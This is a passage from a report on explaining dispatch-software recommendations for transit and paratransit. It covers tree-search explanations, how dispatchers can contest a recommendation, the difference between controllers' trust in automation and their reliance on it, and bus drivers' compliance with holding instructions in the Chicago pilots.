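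One of Lu and colleagues' sample answers shows that an explanation can mention the right things and still be wrong. When asked why the player moved left, the program answered that it had rejected moving down because of a high risk of 34.1%, but a few lines later it gave that risk as 78.4%. The risk of moving left was 58.4%, so if the first figure were right, moving down would have been safer. The answer also left out one of the available moves without giving a reason, as Lu and colleagues point out. In dispatch, an ordinary program could compare every number in an answer with the search tree before the dispatcher saw it, and check that the answer covered every van.

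### What a search tree can't tell a dispatcher

A search tree contains a sample of possible futures, so the absence of a problem in the tree is not a guarantee. Suppose a van has a 2% chance of delivering a rider late, and treat the futures as independent. The chance that none of n futures shows a late arrival is

0.98ⁿ.

If a van has a 2% chance of arriving late, the chance that none of 150 independently simulated futures shows a late arrival is about 5%, so the search would probably reveal the risk. The chance of missing it rises to 22% with 74 futures and 82% with ten. Monte Carlo tree search simulates fewer futures for options that look poor, so a rejected van may have only a handful. In that case, the dispatcher learns very little if the explainer reports no late arrivals for that van.

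The AG formula, which tests whether a van is "always on time", makes this worse because a single late future makes it false. For example, the recommended van and a rejected van might each have a 2% risk of being late in any given future. If the search examines 150 futures for the recommended van and ten for the rejected one, the recommended van has a 95% chance of failing the test, compared with 18% for the rejected van. The recommended van looks less reliable only because the search examined more of its futures. A fair comparison would examine about the same number of futures for both vans and report how many were late, such as "3 of 150" and "4 of 150".

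The percentages that the explainer reports are helpful, but the program calculates them over the nodes of the tree. A figure of 10% for late arrivals therefore describes only the part of the tree that the search explored, and the real chance may be higher or lower. More searching also can't correct for unrealistic travel times in the simulation.

*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes a board-game program that can report a "proven win" when it has searched a branch to the end of the game, and otherwise only a likely one. Dispatch has no final position, but an explanation can similarly separate facts about the current schedule from estimates of the future. "Another rider has Van A's wheelchair position" comes from the van's manifest, and the dispatcher can confirm it with the driver. "Van B would be late in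 10% of futures" depends on the simulation, so to check it the dispatcher would have to question the travel times or ask for more futures. An explanation that states both with equal confidence makes it harder for the dispatcher to know what to check.

### From an answer to a different decision

An explanation may still leave the dispatcher without good grounds for changing the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue this about automated decisions on matters such as loans. Common explanation methods can reveal that a model makes mistakes somewhere close to a person's case, but not that it was wrong about that person. They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision, and all three have counterparts in dispatch:

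- *Wrong information.* The rider in Van A's wheelchair position cancelled, but nobody updated the manifest.
- *Missing information.* The road to the pick-up is under water.
- *Equally good models that disagree.* Tree search relies on random samples, so two runs on the same data could recommend different vans. If so, the choice is close, and the dispatcher has a good reason to decide it on other grounds.

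The first two usually come from the dispatcher, a driver or the rider, and no explanation of the search will contain them. But an explanation can show which facts the decision relied on, so that someone can notice if one is wrong.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between enough evidence to start a review of a decision and enough to overturn it. They write about people subject to fully automated decisions and leave aside cases where a person has the final say, but the distinction is also useful for dispatchers challenging a recommendation. A review may only involve running the software again, so a dispatcher's hunch should be enough to start one. Replacing the plan should require stronger evidence because it affects other riders.

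Huang and Grote also discuss "explanation hacking", in which an organisation picks the explanations that suit it. A fixed list of questions can have this effect without anyone intending it. If the list has no question about other passengers' ride times, a dispatcher who relies on it may never find out that the software is making those rides longer. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own alternatives. In a control room, the time before the van has to leave would set the limit.

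To test an alternative, the software has to plan again with it in place. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) shows how to do this with an optimisation model. If a user asks why an activity does not finish at a certain time, the program adds a constraint that forces it to, or forbids that time if the user asks why it does. The same approach would work for trains. Suppose the best plan holds a freight train for an express and causes 100 minutes of delay. If the dispatcher asks why the freight train doesn't go first, the solver runs again with that order fixed and finds a plan that causes 112 minutes of delay. The dispatcher can then weigh the extra 12 minutes against anything the model leaves out.

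With tree search, the software would simulate assigning the rider to Van B and to Van C, using the same sampled requests for both so that neither gets an easier set. The dispatcher has to enter any correction before the new search starts, or the software will repeat its mistake. The software also should not send the original assignment to the driver while the search runs.

A dispatcher who moves a trip to help one rider may not see which other riders the change inconveniences. Spare's *Managing the day of service*, a set of training slides from 2026, shows one way to display this. In its example, a dispatcher fits an extra rider into a van's schedule, and the screen compares two other riders' punctuality before and after the change. One rider, already running 10 minutes late, would be 9 minutes late instead, but their detour would exceed the limit by 3 minutes. The other would stay on time.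 The dispatcher can exclude either rider from the change, or lock the new trip to a particular vehicle's shift.

Spare uses "override" to mean extending a rider's time limits, whereas elsewhere it usually means replacing the software's decision. The settings in the slides let dispatchers go up to 60 minutes beyond a rider's time window, and let the software go up to 30 minutes beyond it automatically. An agency told that "the system supports overrides" might think only of dispatchers overruling the software, and not realize that the software can also extend riders' time limits by itself. The slides are a vendor's demonstration and do not include evidence that dispatchers make better choices with this screen.

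Spare advises dispatchers to log the "why" behind every intervention. They may not have time to write an explanation, so a short list of reasons with room for a comment is more realistic than an empty box. Without reasons, a count of overrides shows only that dispatchers disagreed with the software. If the log shows that several of them moved trips away from the same clinic because boarding there takes ten minutes and the software allows four, the agency can correct the boarding time. The log should also include cases where a dispatcher challenged a recommendation and then accepted it, since the explanation may have been missing or unclear.

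The record needs to cover the options the software had as well as the dispatcher's actions. In another example from the slides, someone asks Spare's assistant why a trip was late. It answers that the driver started the shift almost 25 minutes behind schedule, and that repeated attempts to re-optimise never fully recovered the time. That may be true, but it does not explain why the trip stayed with that driver once the delay was known. To find out, the agency would need a record of which other vans were available at the time and what the software predicted would happen if it used one of them.

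## Trust and reliance among the people at the desk

A log of overrides records what dispatchers did with the software's recommendations, but not what they thought of them. A dispatcher may accept a plan they doubt because they are busy answering phones, or reject one they trust because it would take too long to carry out. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and later research on control rooms has widely adopted their definition of trust.

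### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as sending the van the software picked. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability also affect whether the person then relies on it.

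*Acceptance* is willingness to have the system and work with it, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Clicking "accept" on a single recommendation is reliance, not acceptance in this sense.

*Calibrated trust* matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities *overtrust* and trust that falls short of them *distrust*. As an example of overtrust, they cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. Out of distrust, workers in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

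Trust can be right on average and still be badly calibrated. Dispatch software might pick a good van 95% of the time on ordinary days but only 60% of the time when a bridge is closed. If four in five decisions fall on ordinary days, it picks a good van 88% of the time overall. A dispatcher who expects 88% every day trusts the software far too much when the bridge is closed and slightly too little the rest of the time. Lee and See use *resolution* to mean how precisely a person's trust distinguishes such levels of capability.

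Reliance can also exceed trust. A signaller whose area is too busy to work by hand will leave Automatic Route Setting (ARS) on, whatever they think of it. Reliance can fall below trust when train dispatchers have no time to carry out ADA-PMB's good recommendations, as Zieger and Richta found, so low use would be poor evidence of distrust.

### Watching signallers work

The most detailed field evidence comes from an observation study of British signallers who use ARS, which sets routes for trains without showing what it will do next. *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) describes the doctoral research in which the study began, which also included interviews and a simulator experiment. The study appeared as a journal article in 2018.

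The researchers chose four signalling centres where staff reportedly used ARS to different degrees. In each they picked two workstations, matched across the centres as closely as possible for the demands on the signaller. They observed each workstation three times, always from 4:30 to 6:00 in the afternoon, and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. This produced 24 observations of 90 minutes, with 1,080 entries each. Three signallers happened to be on duty for two visits each, so 21 people took part. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS.

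| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | under 1% to 21% |

Monitoring meant only watching the screens. Quiet time covered anything not directly related to signalling, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea. Nobody left the desk for as long as three minutes. The signallers intervened for about eight of the 90 minutes, typically for a few seconds at a time.

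After their first or only session, each signaller rated 19 statements, such as "ARS is always available for use" and "I trust ARS", on a five-point scale. Trust was neutral on average, but three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted ARS. Only one signaller chose to work without it during the observations, so at least two of those three relied on it anyway.

The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Most also considered it less competent than themselves. Their trust depended on the situation, as calibrated trust should, but the researchers did not measure how often ARS made poor decisions in either condition, so it is unclear whether that trust was accurate.

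### Who intervened, and what they thought of ARS

To connect the answers with behaviour, the researchers compared each signaller with others at the same workstation and sorted the signallers into low, medium and high groups for each activity. They left out repeat visits and two observations with significant disruption, which reduced the sample to 19 people. Eight of them intervened little and five intervened a lot.

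The low-intervention group agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, that it gives information about its intended actions, and that they could rely on it to function properly. They also had more faith in it in unfamiliar situations and more overall trust. The high-intervention group was more likely to call it unpredictable. Signallers with more quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in routing decisions they were unsure about. The amount of monitoring was not related to any of the answers.

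Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that trust comes mainly from reliability and competence. Here the groups did not differ in their answers about competence, and the researchers concluded that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical work. That is plausible, but a comparison of eight people with five can easily miss a difference. Every signaller also agreed that ARS was competent in normal running, so their answers on that point varied too little to be readily linked to differences in behaviour.

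The number of comparisons is another problem. Nineteen statements and three activities make 57 comparisons, and about three would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Nine passed, which is more than chance would suggest, but they are not independent findings, since a signaller who likes ARS will probably agree with several favourable statements. A strict correction for 57 comparisons would require a probability below about 0.1% for each, and even the strongest result, at between 1% and 2%, does not meet that.

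Even if the relationship is real, its direction is unclear. Signallers may intervene because they distrust ARS, or they may distrust it because they have had to correct it so often. Answering the questionnaire straight after a shift could strengthen the second effect. Signallers who step in early may also seldom see what ARS would have done, which would give them fewer chances to learn how it works. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, although he was at the same workstation and both days reportedly ran smoothly, so the amount of intervention is not simply a fixed trait of the person.

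The researchers treated an intervention as a failure to use the automation. An intervention may equally be good signalling, but they did not assess whether the interventions helped.

### What signallers said in interviews

In separate interviews, ten ARS users discussed their opinions of the system, its performance, their knowledge of it and how they worked with it. Their understanding of ARS and their ability to predict it were generally low, but they had developed largely successful ways of coping and used it effectively.

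This appears to conflict with the questionnaire, in which most answers about understanding were positive. The statement about why ARS makes its decisions scored lowest of the three on understanding, so signallers may know what ARS does without knowing why. People can also feel that they understand a system and still predict it badly. A trainer could check this by pausing a simulator before a junction, asking the signaller which train ARS will send first, and then resuming the simulation.

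Balfe also reports trouble caused by poor programming and planning data. A signaller who distrusts ARS for that reason may actually distrust the people who prepare its timetable. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) similarly finds that air traffic controllers continuously assess their colleagues and institutions as well as their tools. A single rating of trust in "the system" can combine trust in all three, so an agency that redesigns the screen in response to a low score may be fixing the wrong problem.

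### Newer studies of controllers

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 involve both working transit controllers and AI recommendations. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta reviewed the research in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* and concluded that the design of these tools still lacks strategies for validating them with users. New systems continue to appear without this validation. For example, Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) state in *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching* that their evidence comes from a simulator and includes no user studies.

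The largest recent study of controllers, *Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* (Wang, Fang and Bao, 2025), surveyed 214 experienced subway dispatchers in five Chinese cities about the established system they use to monitor trains and respond to emergencies. Wang, Fang and Bao kept 160 responses after removing those that looked careless or contradictory. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, the dispatchers averaged 3.7 for a statement that they had confidence in the system and 4.9 for one that they relied on it for practically all routine monitoring. The confidence statement also covered emergencies, which may have lowered its score, but these dispatchers seem to be another group that relies on a system more than it trusts it.

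Wang and colleagues estimated that dispatchers whose trust was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) above average reported routine reliance about 0.2 standard deviations higher. In emergencies, trust had no detectable direct effect on reliance. The researchers suggest that dispatchers in emergencies confirm information through several channels instead of depending on one system. Knowledge of the system did not directly predict trust, in contrast to the British signallers' reports of their understanding.

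The survey relied on dispatchers' own accounts of what they did, and they filled it in under the supervision of duty managers or more senior staff, which may have made them careful in their answers. One of the three trust statements was also about whether they used other channels to check the system's information. Checking is a behaviour, so the measure of trust partly overlapped with the behaviour it was being compared with.

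A project in Karlsruhe, Germany, came closer to testing AI recommendations. *Driving Trust and Addressing Ethical Challenges in Transportation through Explainable AI*, a 2025 conference talk by Bayer, describes a model that suggests when a delayed tram should turn back before the end of its route. The developers trained it on records of tram positions, timetables and dispatchers' past interventions. Dispatchers who were shown a mock-up asked where the close button was. One disliked being told what to do and felt the suggestion was an order.

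The developers added a prominent close button and a display of the factors behind each suggestion, such as the delay, the number of passengers on board and the wait for the next tram. A student then asked 11 dispatchers about the new mock-up. When asked whether they would have time to look at the explanations in real work, everyone who answered agreed to some degree. Most also agreed that the explanations helped them understand why the software had suggested a measure, and some were neutral.

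These are encouraging signs of acceptance, but it is hard to judge from a mock-up how much time a dispatcher has. Frequent agreement with the suggestions also would not prove that they were good, because the model learned from dispatchers' past decisions and might repeat their habits, including any bad ones.

Two studies from related fields show why reliance needs careful interpretation. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of partly automated train driving in which controllers' workload rose. Information from the driving system did not fit the functions and procedures of their existing traffic management system. Controllers might ignore such information simply because they are busy. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) reports that ambulance dispatchers used an automatic assignment system less as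 emergencies became more complex, although agencies introduce such systems largely to help with complex cases. Usage figures alone do not show whether the dispatchers are missing useful help or sensibly relying less on software that handles complex cases badly.

### Do explanations lead to better use?

The evidence gets weaker at each step of a common argument for explaining recommendations, which is that explanations raise understanding, understanding raises trust, and trust improves use.

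People tend to report that explanations help them understand. The Karlsruhe dispatchers said so, as did most of the people who rated the Vanderbilt explainer for paratransit. But people can feel informed and still be unable to predict the software or spot its mistakes. Bayer cautions that the Karlsruhe display shows correlations in the data and may miss the true reason for turning a tram back. If the real cause was an accident that a driver reported by radio, the display will point to something else because the model never had that information.

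Evidence from the signallers gives some support for a link from understanding to trust, but the subway survey suggests that the link is weak. In Wang and colleagues' model, an extra standard deviation of knowledge went with 0.55 standard deviations more perceived clarity of the interface, and an extra standard deviation of clarity went with 0.23 more trust. Through clarity, then, an extra standard deviation of knowledge went with only about 0.12 more trust. The corresponding effect on routine reliance was about 0.02, which an agency would hardly notice.

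Understanding the software should also lower trust in it in some cases. A dispatcher who learns that ADA-PMB does not check whether a train has a crew should be more suspicious when the software recommends an early departure. If dispatchers rate the software as less trustworthy after its limits are explained, the explanation may have worked.

More trust leads to better use of the software only when its recommendations are good, because it also makes the controller more likely to carry out a bad one. In experiments in other fields, explanations have sometimes helped people detect wrong outputs and sometimes encouraged them to rely on the software too much.

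Bayer cites a favourable example from a Siemens factory, where 48 workers inspected 200 images of electronic products in 35 minutes with an AI's help. Workers who saw a heat map of the areas the AI had focused on did significantly better than those who saw only its quality score. The benefit may not have come from trust, because a heat map shows workers where to look and they can then see for themselves whether there is a defect. A train dispatcher cannot check a 20-minute forecast that way. The factory result probably applies best to facts a dispatcher can confirm, such as whether a van's wheelchair position is free.

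### Telling calibration from acceptance

A test can show that controllers' trust is calibrated only if some of the recommendations are wrong. In a hypothetical trial with 100 recommendations, 80 good and 20 bad, a controller makes an error by rejecting a good one or accepting a bad one.

| Dispatcher | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
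| Ana | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92 |
| Ben, without explanations | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Ben, with explanations | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 77 |

Ana and Ben start with the same acceptance rate, but only Ana can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Explanations make Ben more willing to accept any recommendation. He makes more correct decisions because most of the recommendations are good, but he is no better at recognising the bad ones and now accepts almost all of them. An agency that looked only at satisfaction, acceptance or total correct decisions would conclude that the explanations had worked.

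Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice should be counted separately. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) does this for people answering questions with an AI's help, who missed out on useful help in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled in 1.7%. In dispatch, the consequences of each error would also matter. Missing a slightly better train order may cause a minute's delay, while accepting a van that cannot take a wheelchair leaves someone at the kerb.

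*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes a design that a transit agency could borrow. Members of the public played the commander of a spacecraft and decided whether to land a probe on Mars. The study had two phases, each with 90 participants. In one, the AI was always right about the landing path. In the other, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a particular condition that participants were not told about. Some participants first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle, while others went straight to the proposed path. All recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's.

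Srivastava and colleagues found that participants who saw the conditions first made better judgements, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. They were also better at working out when the AI failed, and their trust was better calibrated. However, the study's participants were not experts and had no time limit. A dispatcher facing eight conflicts could not write down an answer to each one before looking at the recommendation.

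A training simulator would suit this method better than a live desk. The trainer could close a platform without entering the closure in the software, ask dispatchers for their own train order, show them the software's recommendation and record whether they changed their minds. The simulator could then run both orders and compare the delays, which is impossible in live service. Asking dispatchers how confident they are in each recommendation would measure their trust separately from what they do. If dispatchers accept more bad recommendations when the trainer adds trains, but remain just as doubtful about them, their trust has not changed and the workload is the likelier cause. In that case, adding a second dispatcher might help much more than improving the software's explanations.

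## When drivers do not follow the instruction

After a controller accepts a recommendation, a driver still has to carry it out. *Driver compliance* means that drivers follow instructions. It is separate from constraint compliance, which means that the plan and the service stay within their hard limits. If a supervisor tells a bus driver to wait three minutes and the driver leaves after 30 seconds, the driver has not complied, but the service may still be within every limit, with less even gaps between buses. Following an instruction can also breach a limit. In the Chicago bus pilots, the software's formula protected the driver's minimum break before a trip but not the break after it, so a driver who held for a long time as instructed could reach the far terminal with too little time to rest.

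Sometimes a refusal prevents a mistake. Suppose the software recommends a hold because the next bus seems to be 12 minutes behind. That bus has lost its GPS signal, and the driver can already see it in the mirror, so the driver ignores the hold and leaves. A compliance log would record this as non-compliance, although it was the right decision. Mass Transit's *From Research to Practice* (2017), an account by Georgia Tech researchers of holding trials on three live routes, reports that signal losses of several minutes caused substantial problems on one of them.

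### Two pilots in Chicago

The best recent evidence on driver compliance comes from the two Chicago pilots, which Rodriguez and colleagues ran with the Chicago Transit Authority (CTA) and reported in 2025. In both, supervisors relayed the learned model's holding instructions to drivers.

The first pilot took place on Route 81 from 17 to 21 October 2022. Driver shortages were forcing the CTA to cancel 15–25% of the route's daily trips, and supervisors usually responded by sending the next bus out early. During the pilot, the software recommended departure times for buses leaving one terminal in the morning and afternoon peaks. The CTA assigned the route an extra supervisor, who gave drivers their instructions in person and confirmed each one in an app.

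Of 158 trips, 80 had an adjusted departure time. Drivers left within 45 seconds of the instructed time on 28 of those 80 trips, or 35%. They complied less often the further the instructed time was from the timetable. When supervisors asked for a departure three to five minutes early, every driver who did not comply left later than instructed, and so closer to the scheduled time.

The 45-second test may account for part of this pattern. If the instructed time is only 30 seconds from the scheduled one, a driver who ignores the instruction and leaves on schedule counts as compliant. A driver who is told to leave four minutes early and leaves three minutes early counts as non-compliant, despite making three-quarters of the adjustment. The share of each adjustment that drivers made would be a fairer measure of compliance.

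The second pilot ran on Route 66 during the afternoon rush from 6 to 17 November 2023. Two supervisors covered three stops near the start of the busy westbound run. They had no radio link to the drivers, so they met the buses at the kerb and drove between stops when necessary. The app recorded 174 holding instructions, and Rodriguez and colleagues classed 99 of them, or 56.9%, as followed.

They attribute the higher rate to the supervisor at the stop, who could enforce the hold. That may be part of the reason, but Route 81's drivers also got their instructions from a supervisor in person. The tasks also differed. Route 66's drivers only had to stay longer at stops where the CTA already required them to wait if they were early, whereas many on Route 81 had to leave before their scheduled time.

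The two rates also measure different things. On Route 66, the researchers estimated how long passengers needed to get on and off each bus and subtracted this from the time the bus spent at the stop. They counted an instruction as followed if the remaining time was longer than on 90% of trips without one. About 10% of trips without an instruction would also pass this test, so about 17 of the 174 instructions might have counted as followed even if every driver had ignored them. The test could also miss short holds. Comparing 35% with 56.9% therefore doesn't show how much difference a supervisor at the stop makes.

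### What happened to waiting times

Rodriguez and colleagues calculated average waits from the gaps between buses:

average wait = (H / 2) × (1 + (σ / H)²)

Here H is the average headway and σ is the standard deviation of the headways. If buses come exactly every 8 minutes, riders who arrive at random wait 4 minutes on average. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 14 minutes, the average headway is still 8 minutes, but the average wait is 6.25 minutes because most riders arrive during a long gap.

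Waits were shorter during both pilots than in the two weeks before each one. But the number of trips also changed, and more buses would shorten waits even without better control. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by comparing the wait during the pilot with the wait expected from the same number of trips if the gaps between buses had stayed as uneven, relative to their average, as before.

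| Pilot | Average wait, before → during | Change | Trips per day, before → during | Change, allowing for trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 81, morning | 7.25 → 6.62 min | −8.7% | 20.7 → 21.2 | about −6% |
| Route 81, afternoon | 8.28 → 6.63 min | −19.9% | 20.9 → 22.2 | about −15% |
| Route 66, afternoon | 5.13 → 4.83 min | −5.8% | 43.3 → 41.7 | about −9% |

The correction may still be too small for Route 81, because each trip the CTA did not cancel also closed a double gap in service. On Route 66, waits fell even though fewer buses ran, so the smallest headline figure understates the improvement.

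Route 66 also offers the best evidence that the holds themselves helped. Compared with the earlier weeks, waits were the same or worse before the holding stops, but shorter after them and along the rest of the route. The improvements began at different places before and after four o'clock, matching where the supervisors were working. Better weather or lighter traffic across the city would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

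### How much can the learned model claim?

The pilots changed several things at once, giving both routes dedicated supervisors, a new app and closer attention from the CTA. Before the Route 81 pilot, the afternoon supervisor had been less effective at managing departures than the morning one, which may help explain the larger afternoon gain. On Route 66, nobody had been applying any control strategy, so a much simpler method might also have helped.

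Supervisors on Route 66 also took actions the software had not recommended. Eight times, they told a very late bus coming the other way to turn back a few stops before the terminal so that its next trip could start on schedule. The passengers still on board, usually only a few, had to get off and wait for the next bus. Most of the turned buses ended up well spaced between the buses ahead and behind, and in three cases the supervisor also seems to have held the bus to even out the gaps. Eight cases are too few to measure the benefit, but any benefit should be credited to the supervisors, since the model could recommend only holds.

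The app also offered the hold calculated by the even-headway rule as a fallback. Rodriguez and colleagues do not report separate results for the two methods, so it is unclear whether the neural network did better than the rule would have done with the same supervisors.

Trials elsewhere have produced gains without a learned model. Fabian (2017), in *Improving high-frequency transit reliability*, tested an even-headway rule at a terminal of Boston's Green Line, a light rail line. Only 49% of trips left within 45 seconds of the recommended time, but when departures followed the recommendations, the average wait was 15% shorter. That figure may overstate the rule's benefit if drivers found it easier to comply when the line was already running well.

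*Making Headway*, by Johnston and Prokosch, describes an even simpler trial on Boston's bus Route 1. On 4 September 2024, the transit agency assigned one dispatcher to the route for 12 hours, with instructions to ignore the timetable and keep the gaps between buses (headways) even. The dispatcher's screen did not show headways or recommend holds. Bunching was still 38–40% lower than on comparison days. One day is a small sample, but the result suggests that making headways somebody's job can substantially reduce bunching.

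The lines and measures differ, so these figures can't show which method works best. The Chicago pilots are good evidence that supervisors with up-to-date information can shorten waits by holding buses, but weak evidence that the learned model in particular helps. To measure the model's effect, an agency could keep the same supervisors and app and randomly choose each day whether to recommend the neural network's holds, the even-headway rule's holds or none. If the rule did as well as the network, the agency should prefer the rule, because supervisors can check it and explain it to drivers.

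### Simulating drivers who ignore instructions

Rodriguez and colleagues allowed for imperfect compliance when they trained the model. In the simulator, each bus held for a random 50% to 100% of the instructed time, so a four-minute instruction produced a hold of two to four minutes, averaging three. *Cooperative bus holding and stop-skipping* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier simulations in which the team's learned method coped better with imperfect compliance than a standard headway rule did.

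Training of this kind prepares a model for drivers who cut holds short, but not for drivers who refuse outright or for the tendency on Route 81 to drift back towards the timetable. If the model learns that drivers hold for three minutes when told to hold for four, it may also issue a four-minute instruction when a three-minute hold is needed, and a driver who follows the instruction exactly will then wait too long.

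Rodriguez and colleagues cite a simulation study by Phillips, del Rio and colleagues (2015), *Quantifying the effects of driver non-compliance and communication system failure*, to explain how waits could fall on Route 81 with only 35% compliance. In the simulation, 50% compliance kept 88% of the greatest possible benefit if every vehicle was equally likely to comply. The benefit fell substantially when the same vehicles never complied.

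An earlier version of the work, Phillips, Muñoz and colleagues (2013), in *Limitations in the Implementation of Real-Time Information Control Strategies Preventing Bus Bunching*, shows why the distribution matters so much. It simulates 15 buses on a route with 30 stops. Whenever a bus reaches a stop, an optimisation program recalculates the holds. The measure of success is

benefit kept = (wait with no control − wait with some holds ignored) / (wait with no control − wait with every hold followed).

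A result of 100% means ignoring the instructions did no harm, and a negative result means riders would have been better off with no control.

| Holds ignored | Benefit kept if drivers miss holds at random | Benefit kept if the same buses never hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (3 of 15 buses) | 99% | 56% |
| 40% (6 of 15 buses) | 83% | −24% |

When a driver misses a hold at random, the program can correct the gap at the next stop. But a bus that never holds runs faster than the others and keeps catching up with the one in front. Even one such bus out of 15 cut the benefit to 80%, a larger loss than when drivers missed 40% of holds at random.

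With 50% random compliance, the benefit was 66% or 81% in the 2013 version, depending on the length of the holds, compared with 88% in the later version. The program tended to overreact, so with full compliance it worked best when buses held for only half the calculated time. When drivers randomly ignored half the instructions, full-length holds worked better because the missed holds already offset some of the overreaction. Some of the apparent tolerance for non-compliance therefore exists because the calculated holds were too long. Full-length holds did not help when the same buses never complied.

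Phillips and colleagues found that letting the program account for which buses would not hold made the gaps between buses more irregular. The program assumed that buses could not overtake each other, so it also stopped holding the buses in front of the non-compliant ones. An agency that wants its software to plan around certain drivers would first have to make sure the software can represent what those drivers do.

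The simulation also does not explain the gain on Route 81 well. Phillips and colleagues assumed that buses always carried out holds at the terminal and varied compliance only at later stops, but supervisors on Route 81 gave instructions only at the terminal. Drivers who made part of an adjustment may explain some of the gain, and the additional trips and the second supervisor may explain more.

It matters, then, whether the same drivers refuse repeatedly. Rodriguez and colleagues cite Maltzan's *Using real-time data to improve reliability on high-frequency transit services* (2015), which found that a minority of Boston bus drivers accounted for a large share of early and late departures from terminals. In both Chicago pilots, the drivers on non-compliant trips tended to have more seniority. This is consistent with some drivers repeatedly refusing but does not establish it, because the comparison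 counts trips and does not track individual drivers over time. Junior drivers may also have received more instructions, or different ones, if delays affected them more. The CTA could investigate by matching the app's records to individual drivers.

### Why drivers refuse

Two surveys help explain the pilots. Martínez-Estupiñan, Delgado and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding what elements influence a bus driver to use headway regularity tools*, studied drivers on two routes in Santiago, Chile, where an on-board device told them how to keep gaps even. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Bus Drivers' Behavioral Intention to Comply with Real-Time Control Instructions*, analysed 258 responses from drivers in Changsha and Fuzhou, China. These drivers had only seen a description and pictures of such a system, so their answers show what they expected to do. On a five-point scale, their average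 intention to comply was 3.52 off-peak and 3.12 in the peak, when bunching does the most harm.

Drivers often worry about their breaks. Some in Chicago believed that a late departure would shorten their rest at the end of the trip. Rodriguez and colleagues respond that regular service makes journey times, and therefore breaks, more consistent. On Route 66, however, the time within which 90% of trips finished fell by only 0.7 minutes. A driver who has just held for three minutes can reasonably expect a shorter break on that trip, even if drivers as a group benefit over time.

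*Punctuality rules* can lead drivers to ignore an instruction. The CTA told drivers that it would not enforce punctuality during the pilot, but a week's exemption may do little to reassure a driver who has kept to a timetable for years. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier trial in Santiago in which drivers ignored instructions mainly because they did not know whether to follow the tablet or the timetable. Some Chinese bus companies set a daily number of trips and a maximum time for each, so a driver who obeys a hold may get a worse performance rating. Johnston and Prokosch see the same conflict in Boston, where the agency promises riders frequent service but has its staff manage each trip to the timetable.

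*Traffic and street layout* may leave drivers little choice. According to Chen and colleagues, almost all the drivers in the Santiago survey agreed that congestion and the lack of separate bus lanes made instructions extremely difficult to follow at peak times. Some of Route 66's holding stops were just before traffic lights, where a driver who waited for the full hold could get stuck for another cycle. A held bus can also block the road or take up space that another route's bus needs.

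Chen and colleagues conclude that drivers' intention to comply is most strongly influenced by whether they expect compliance to benefit the service. However, their data suggest that a route's lanes and stops matter at least as much at peak times. Drivers' ratings of their route's lanes and stops had a correlation of 0.70 with intention to comply, compared with 0.50 for expected benefits. The statistical model could not directly show how much lanes and stops matter, because it allowed them to affect intention only through drivers' sense of control.

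Passengers put pressure on drivers too. When a bus is held at a stop, they can see that the doors are open and the road is clear, but not that the next bus is 14 minutes behind. They complain to the driver, who did not choose the hold. Drivers in China expected such dissatisfaction, and Chen and colleagues suggest a screen on the bus to explain what is happening.

Finally, some drivers trust their own judgement more than the instruction. In Santiago, drivers over 50 considered themselves faster and better at keeping regular gaps than younger drivers did, and they seemed more reluctant to use the device. Less experienced drivers found its information accurate and felt it had improved their driving. This matches the seniority pattern in Chicago, but the Chinese survey found no significant difference in intention by years of driving experience.

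Drivers' confidence in their own judgement is easy to confuse with their confidence that they can follow an instruction. Rodriguez and colleagues cite the Chinese survey as evidence that more confident drivers are less willing to comply, and its abstract also describes the effect as negative. But in the detailed results, drivers who were more confident that they *could* comply had a stronger intention to do so off-peak (coefficient +0.20), and confidence had no clear effect in the peak. An agency that read only the abstract might hesitate to train drivers to use the system, even though training could make them more willing to use it.

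### When to correct the driver and when to change the system

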